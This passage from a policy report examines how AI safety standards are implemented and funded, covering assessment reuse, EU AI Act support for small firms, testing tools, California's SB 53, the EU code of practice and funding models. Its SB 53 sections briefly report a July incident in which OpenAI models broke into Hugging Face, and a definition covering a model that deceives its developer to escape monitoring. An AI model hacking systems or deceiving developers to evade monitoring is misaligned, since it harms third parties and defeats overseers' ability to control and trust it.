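| Hours spent on assessing the model | 30,300 | 300 |
| Hours spent on checking the evidence | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hours spent on deployers' own uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total hours | 40,300 | 11,300 |

Reuse halves the number of assessments, from 201 to 101, but cuts the hours by 72% because it eliminates the long assessments. Each deployer needs 110 hours instead of 400. If assessing the model took only 20 hours, reuse would save very little.

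The saving is partly theoretical, because few deployers would spend 300 hours on someone else's model, and most could not get the necessary access. For them, the benefit of pass-through is information they would otherwise lack. It could help the African bank in Okoro and Radeljić's scenario, whose supplier treated the documents as a trade secret, but only if the supplier chose to take part, which Appia's plans do not require.

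### When reuse fails

Evidence about a model can go out of date as soon as the model maker changes the model. With four versions a year, the model maker would need up to 1,200 hours for its assessments, which it could easily manage. The deployers would have more difficulty, because each would also have to check whether the new version had changed the behaviour of its own product. If they repeated their whole assessments every time, they would need 40,000 hours a year, and reusing the model maker's evidence would not reduce that number.

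The evidence may also not cover how a deployer uses the model. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, points out that AI systems can "behave differently across use cases". A model maker might test for bias using English CVs for office jobs, while a deployer uses the model to rank Polish-speaking nurses. If 20 of the 100 deployers had uses different enough to need a full assessment of the model, the total would rise by 6,000 hours to 17,300, still less than half of the original 40,300. A deployer that failed to notice the difference would skip the 300-hour assessment and have no good evidence about its tool.

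Deployers may also be unable to check the evidence they receive. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what readers of a frontier evaluation need to know, including which system the testers used, which tools the model had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. The list is useful for deployers too, because an engineer with those details can judge in ten hours whether a test is relevant. An engineer who gets only a certificate and a one-page summary has to take the model maker's word for it. A small deployer without an engineer has to do so even with the full details.

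Reusing one assessment also spreads its mistakes. If it missed a serious flaw in the model, all 100 deployers would rely on the same wrong result. A hundred separate assessments would be more likely to find the flaw, but many deployers would run the same tests, so the advantage would be smaller than if each used different ones. The obvious remedy is to use some of the time saved for a second assessment by someone the model maker did not choose, which would take another 300 hours, or three per deployer.

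None of this has been tested in practice yet. The founding members planned to release a full white paper and detailed specifications in August 2026, according to Nemko Digital. A white paper was available at the launch, but the Appia Foundation says in its FAQ that members are still drafting the specifications, and these do not appear to have come out by early December. Appia has also left open whether it will run its own certification schemes.

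Appia's specifications will be free, but some will refer to ISO/IEC standards that companies have to buy. Only Appia's members can write the specifications, and Clubic notes that these members include companies the AI Act is meant to regulate. Appia plans an advisory board with members from universities, governments and civil society. Adding a few small deployers would also be useful, since they will depend most on other people's evidence.

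### Help for small companies under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives small companies priority access, usually free, to the sandboxes where authorities supervise tests of AI systems. This helps companies that lack money and knowledge, because a start-up can ask an official what a rule means before it pays a lawyer or builds the wrong product. But a national authority with five employees could supervise very few projects at once, so its lack of staff could keep even companies with priority waiting.

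As passed in 2024, the Act also lets microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, meet some parts of the quality management requirements in a simplified way. This helps with staffing, because a company of six cannot spare one person to run a quality system full time. The company still has to manage risks, test its system and report serious incidents like any other provider.

Few companies will benefit from this simplification, because the duty to have a quality system applies to providers of high-risk AI, and most small companies only use AI that someone else made. Customers may also undo it by insisting on a full ISO certificate, as a hospital could when buying software from a six-person company.

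The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which opened in October 2025, answers companies' questions about the Act. Its website also has an interactive tool that helps them work out their duties under it. This is a sensible way to address a lack of knowledge, because one good answer can help thousands of companies with the same question. It works less well for questions about a particular product, since even experts cannot clearly classify many uses of AI.

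### Free testing tools

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, in 2024. The user supplies the tasks and chooses which tools the model may use and how to score its answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and keeps a detailed log. It works with models from many developers, and other people have contributed ready-made tests.

A company that uses Inspect saves the money and engineering time of building its own software. The tests and logs have a common format, so an outsider can rerun a test more easily, as Bisconti and Galisai want regulators to be able to do. But the company still has to pay to run the model, and it needs someone who can choose the right tasks and recognise when a low score is due to a poor test.

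AI Verify, from Singapore's government, is closer to what a recruitment agency needs. It combines a checklist about the organisation's procedures with technical tests of whether the system is fair and robust and whether people can explain its results. The agency could use it to compare how often a ranking tool wrongly rejects men and women, but would need access to the tool, past applications, and reliable information about which applicants were suitable. Like the NIST framework, AI Verify sets no pass mark.

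Both tools are most useful to organisations that already have an engineer and some data, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict, but the agency has neither. A trade association or regulator could help such organisations by running the test once on a widely used product and publishing the result. That would address the shortage of staff better than giving the same software to a thousand agencies.

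### Automating compliance

Software can also do some of the compliance work. Marino and Lane propose programs that continuously check and repair AI systems, which would address the shortage of staff. The simpler parts already exist. A program can detect that a supplier has changed its model, rerun last month's tests, and alert someone if the error rate has risen. This would remove much of the repeated work that makes frequent updates expensive for deployers.

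Proving what happened while a system was running is harder. In 2026 the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, an open specification for this kind of evidence, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. It relies on processors that can produce a signed, hard-to-forge record of the software they run. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells such technology and supports TRACE, says customers have no standard way to verify independently how an AI system behaved in use. A deployer could use a signed record to check whether its supplier was running the version that passed the assessment.

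This addresses the shortage of information from suppliers and would make some of the evidence they pass on checkable. But the record can only show that a system ran the stated software and followed the stated rules. If a tool's rules for ranking applicants are unfair, the record will show the deployer that the tool followed them, but not that they are unfair.

Automating paperwork saves companies time, but it makes the documents much weaker evidence of implementation. When a risk assessment took someone 40 hours to write, an auditor could at least infer that the person had thought about the system. A language model can now produce a similar document in minutes from a template and a product description. Auditors will have to rely more on evidence that is harder to invent, such as test logs, interviews, and decisions that the company changed because of what it found.

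### Does a simpler standard protect people less?

Critics of simplification can argue that a company will do only the minimum a standard requires, so a shorter standard lets it do less. Supporters can reply that a demanding standard protects nobody if companies do not use it. Who is right depends on how many companies would adopt the simpler version, how many would switch to it from the harder one, and how dangerous their systems are.

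Suppose 50 companies follow a demanding standard that prevents half of the harm their AI would otherwise cause. If each company would cause one unit of harm, the standard prevents 25 units. A simpler standard prevents only a fifth of the harm, but 300 companies follow it, including the original 50, so it prevents 60 units and is the better choice. Now suppose the original 50 are hospitals and banks that would each cause ten units, while the other 250 companies would still cause one each. The demanding standard prevents 250 units. If the hospitals and banks all switch to the simpler one, the total falls to 150, even though six times as many companies take part.

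The best result, 300 units, would come from having both standards and keeping the hospitals and banks on the demanding one. The two versions of Australia's guidance could work this way, and its screening tool could direct companies with riskier systems to closer supervision. But the guidance is voluntary and companies assess themselves, so a bank could follow Foundations and truthfully say that it uses the government's guidance. Regulators and large customers could prevent this by asking which version a company follows and why.

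Deleting repetition, explaining terms and supplying a form make a standard easier to implement without weakening it, whereas deleting the test that would reveal a biased tool makes it easier but stops it from doing its job. A sensible way to shorten a standard would be to list past failures and keep every requirement that would have caught one of them. Australia started from users' complaints about the text, which are a good way to find out what people cannot follow, but not which requirements prevent harm.

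In their reply, supporters also assume that companies ignore standards because they are difficult. That is plausible for a small business that has never heard of a risk register, but much less so for Google or Microsoft, which have enough lawyers and engineers to follow a long document. Plainer wording also cannot make it easy to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A template will not help much if a business owner doesn't think checking the AI's output is worth the time.

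## Do legal duties and steady funding build the capacity that voluntary adoption lacks?

A legal duty can make a business owner check an AI system's output even if she doesn't think it's worth the time. Supporters of mandatory standards argue that companies will also find the money for the necessary staff and skills, because the law requires the work. Critics reply that organisations without specialists will only produce paperwork, and that some small firms will give up because they can't afford even that.

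### How a duty could build capacity

A company's safety team competes for money with product teams that can promise revenue. A legal duty helps the head of safety argue for funding, because she can tell her colleagues about the fines the company might face if they refuse. It also makes her team harder to cut in a bad year, since someone still has to file the required reports. If many companies have the same duty, universities and consultancies have a reason to train people for it.

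Europe's GDPR is a useful precedent because it requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. About a year after it took effect, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered one. The duty clearly created posts, but it is less clear whether it added expertise, since the officer could be an experienced lawyer or an office manager who took on the role alongside their existing job.

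Critics can cite the GDPR too. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law caused about a third of them to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have protected people's data poorly, so losing them was not entirely harmful, but the drop in new apps is harder to defend.

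Both sides can be right about different duties. An ordinary office can learn to keep an incident log, but a start-up may not be able to find biologists to test a model for dangerous knowledge.

### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made a voluntary practice mandatory. Its main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, their danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for model weights and internal governance.

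SB 53 sets no danger threshold and prescribes no test. Each company decides what its framework promises, and the law's main effect is to make those promises enforceable. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for providing "disclosure of intentions" instead of verified compliance. That is a little harsh, because the law also prohibits a company from making misleading statements about following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

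Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Staff have to carry out these duties every few months, so companies are more likely to budget for them permanently than for a voluntary commitment they sign once.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but its fines apply only to large developers. The law is therefore unlikely to drive out small firms, but it also does little to build their capacity.

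The EU's AI Act reaches further down, as the comparison shows.

| | SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Minimum revenue | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Company chooses the content and must publish it | Code of practice sets out the content for signatories |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
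| Enforced by | California's attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 would pay about three specialists for a year at $300,000 each. A large company that cared only about the fine might find it cheaper to risk one than to hire a proper team. Several violations, or bad publicity from a lawsuit, would change that calculation. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of €600 million, which gives its head of safety a much stronger case for funding.

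### What changed in California in 2026

Changes in companies' frameworks are better evidence of SB 53's effect than the number of frameworks, because most of the companies the law covers had published one before it came into force. Mistral and Z.ai, which still had none in June 2026, may well fall below the law's revenue threshold.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks. In the six revisions published before 2026, companies added 52 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 113. In the six published since, they added 121 and weakened, removed or moved 117. The timing fits the claim that the law led companies to promise more, but Meta's revision alone accounts for 57 of the new commitments, and Zhu did not test why companies made the changes. Adding a commitment also doesn't show that a company has carried it out.

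SB 53 requires a large developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Zhu checked whether readers could learn from companies' explanations what had changed. Eight revisions came with an explanation, and 64% of the material changes in them were "silent", meaning the explanation did not identify the change and its direction. For about half of these silent changes, the explanation did mention the kind of commitment involved. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels, but the revision also removed one example of a danger level, a doubling of the speed of AI research.

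The silent share was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, and Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding. But there is no sign in these figures that a duty to explain changes made them easier to find. Changes that weakened commitments were silent more often (70%) than changes that strengthened them (52%). A lack of staff is a poor explanation for the silence, since any word processor can compare two versions of a document. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

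xAI published no explanation at all for its June 2026 revision, which contained 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Together with its parent company, SpaceX, xAI earns far more than $500 million a year. If Zhu's search missed nothing, xAI may have broken the law, although SB 53 does not define a "material modification" of a framework.

The clearest sign of new work is a separate compliance framework that Anthropic first issued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It repeats the law's duty to justify changes within 30 days and adds a list of changes, which the law does not require. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

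Within six weeks, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as calling the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December.

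California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Those are general legal claims that California could have made without SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has the same problem and that the suit singles it out.

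SB 53 may not have required a report of the July incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says advocates of stronger regulation want a lower bar. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first.

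The law may have built some capacity inside the government. After it passed, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. More evidence will come in 2027, when the state must start publishing yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblowers' reports.

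### The EU code of practice

The EU code works differently because the binding duties are in the AI Act. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks. A company that signs and follows the code has an agreed way to show that it meets these duties, while one that refuses to sign has to persuade the AI Office by other means.

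*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that following the code gives companies a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the Act reserves that protection for harmonised standards. In practice, the code appeals to companies because their lawyers know what the AI Office expects of signatories.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The code is therefore optional in practice, but its signatories include most of the leading Western developers, and the Act's duties also cover developers that have not signed.

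Signing may also have led to work that the public cannot see. Mistral has published no safety framework, but if its models are powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, it should have given one to the AI Office. The code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and send the office each update within five business days, with an explanation of what changed and why. The office therefore has the documents to check every signatory for unannounced changes, as Zhu points out, but it would still need staff to read them.

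The code requires signatories to arrange independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified assessors. This exception keeps an honest company from breaking the code just because assessors such as METR are busy. But a company could also search half-heartedly and report that nobody suitable was available, so the AI Office should ask whom the company approached and what access it offered.

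The clearest evidence on enforcement concerns a much easier task, publishing a summary of training data. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026. It then asked more than 30 companies about missing summaries. According to Mondaq, these companies had not taken part in its informal talks about compliance either. Some may have only older models, which have until August 2027, but the missing summaries suggest that companies can leave even fairly simple paperwork undone when a legal duty is not enforced.

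The office could already impose fines when it sent these requests, so the companies' answers will be a better test of whether duties change behaviour. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the general-purpose AI rules yet. The evaluators who now work inside both companies arrived after a series of alarming incidents and, for the most part, after the White House Accord, so their presence cannot be attributed to the code.

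Companies other than frontier AI developers will also sign a code when a binding duty backs it and the work is manageable. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The signatures show adoption, but how many signatories can implement the code will only be clear from the labels they produce.

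### Giving companies and auditors time

If a legal duty takes effect before there are specialists to do the work, companies comply only on paper. Legislators can give people a reason to train by announcing the duty years ahead. A draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement so that the auditing industry could grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law left the requirement out.

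Illinois has kept this approach. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the state's law, signed in July 2026, uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and is the first in the country to require yearly independent audits. The audits begin in 2028, which gives would-be auditors about 18 months to prepare, and they can expect a few very wealthy customers. California may follow, since a panel of experts recommended in November that the state set safety standards and require independent tests throughout a model's training and use. In Congress, none of the three main proposals on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

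Early notice of a legal duty gets companies to prepare only if they believe the deadline will hold. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months shortly before they were due to apply. A supplier that had already hired a compliance team had paid for it earlier than necessary, while a competitor that had done nothing gained more time. The postponement was reasonable because the technical standards were late, but a second one would encourage companies to put off preparing.

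### Four ways to pay

A legal duty requires an organisation to find the money to comply, which is enough for Google but not for a charity or a small country's regulator. Four existing organisations illustrate the main alternatives. None is a perfect model for AI, and their budgets pay for different kinds of work.

| Source of money | Example and approximate size | Stability | Independence from the companies | Help for small organisations |
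|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | Manufacturing Extension Partnership, $175 million a year in federal money | Depends on politics | High | Its main purpose |
| Levy on industry | FINRA, more than $1 billion a year | High | Depends on the rules and the number of payers | Some free tools, but small firms also pay |
| Philanthropic grants | METR, a $17 million grant in 2024 | Depends on a few donors | High for money, lower for access | Free publications |
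| Each company pays | BSI, more than £600 million a year in revenue | High while customers need certificates | Clients choose their certifier | Little for those that cannot pay |

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership is a NIST programme with a centre in every American state. Its advisers help small manufacturers modernise and meet the cybersecurity requirements for defence contractors. States and customers share the cost with the federal government. A similar programme for AI could send an adviser to help a recruitment agency test its ranking tool, which a template cannot do. But in April 2025 NIST told ten of the centres that it would not renew their funding. It reversed the decision within weeks, though advisers with other job offers might have left by then.

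FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed standards body, has a steadier income. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, so they cannot withhold their fees over an inspection they dislike. Larger firms pay more, and the SEC supervises FINRA and reviews its fees. Some of the fees help small firms apply a voluntary standard, because FINRA publishes a cybersecurity checklist for them that draws on a NIST framework.

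Money and supervision do not guarantee good work. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that FINRA had received warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's fraud years before it collapsed, but had failed to stop it. The SEC also missed chances to stop the fraud, so industry funding was probably not the main reason for FINRA's failure.

A more important difference between AI and finance is the number of firms that would fund oversight. FINRA collects from more than 3,000 firms, so losing any one of them wouldn't hurt it much. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the planned Standards Authority a third of its budget, any one of them could threaten to withdraw the money that pays for a third of the staff. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but the companies could still lobby the government to lower the levy, and the authority would still depend on them for specialists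 and information.

Grants can fund testing organizations like METR when neither governments nor customers are ready to pay. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. If all 30 of its employees earned $270,000, the middle of the range for its senior technical staff, the grant would cover their salaries for about two years. METR could develop a good test in that time, but it couldn't promise a regulator ten years of audits. Even with grants, METR depends on the companies for access.

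BSI earns most of its income from certification and other services that customers buy. A certifier funded this way can grow quickly because fees from new customers pay for more auditors, so it doesn't have to persuade a parliament or a donor to fund them. This suits companies that want a certificate and can afford one, but organisations that cannot pay get nothing, and customers can leave a strict certifier for a lenient one.

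No single source of funding suits both frontier developers and small deployers. For frontier oversight, a compulsory levy on the companies makes the most sense, since they can afford it and the public should not have to pay to examine their products. Someone other than the companies should choose the auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the California panel suggests that state officials might assign evaluations and that the state should license auditors, with the power to withdraw a licence from any that lose their independence or expertise. Small deployers need public money because they often have no budget for a certifier and have no product that would attract donors concerned about catastrophic risks.

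The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. If the companies spent $43 million a year on audits, roughly the cost of 144 specialists, a hypothetical surcharge of 5% would raise about $2 million. That is very little for CalCompute, the public computing cluster it is meant to fund. The surcharge would also make audits slightly more expensive, giving companies a reason to buy fewer unless the state decided how many they needed. A levy on revenue or computing power would not create this incentive.

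### Does the money go to writing or to applying?

Public records don't show exactly how much funding goes to writing standards and how much to applying them. Funders usually list grants by recipient and broad purpose, such as research or general support, and the same employee may both draft standards and test models. The large philanthropic grants that are easy to trace, including the $55 million for Georgetown's security centre and the AI Safety Fund's $10 million, went mostly to research, policy advice and test development. Tests help people apply a standard, but grants that pay a hospital or a recruitment agency to use these tests are hard to find.

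The record of public funding is more mixed. SB 53 gave companies new duties but no money to meet them. It also provides for an unpaid 14-member group to plan CalCompute, which could give researchers and start-ups cheaper computing power, but that part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The EU has done more for the users of AI. It and its member states are spending about €220 million over five years on facilities where companies can test AI for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities, with reduced prices for small companies. These facilities help more with implementing standards than with drafting them, though they serve companies that make AI more than those that buy it.

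In the commercial market, certifiers and consultants earn far more from helping customers follow standards, and from checking that they do, than anyone earns from writing them. The complaint that money goes to writing standards is therefore fair for philanthropy but wrong for the market as a whole. Organisations that cannot afford these services get little help, because donors rarely fund them and companies have no reason to serve them for free.

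A donor could change this quite cheaply. The European estimate for the first year of work on one modest AI system is about €29,000, so €10 million would pay for roughly 340 small organisations to implement a standard from scratch. If the grant required them to record their hours and findings, later applicants would know what the work costs, and the standard's writers would learn which requirements organisations could not follow.
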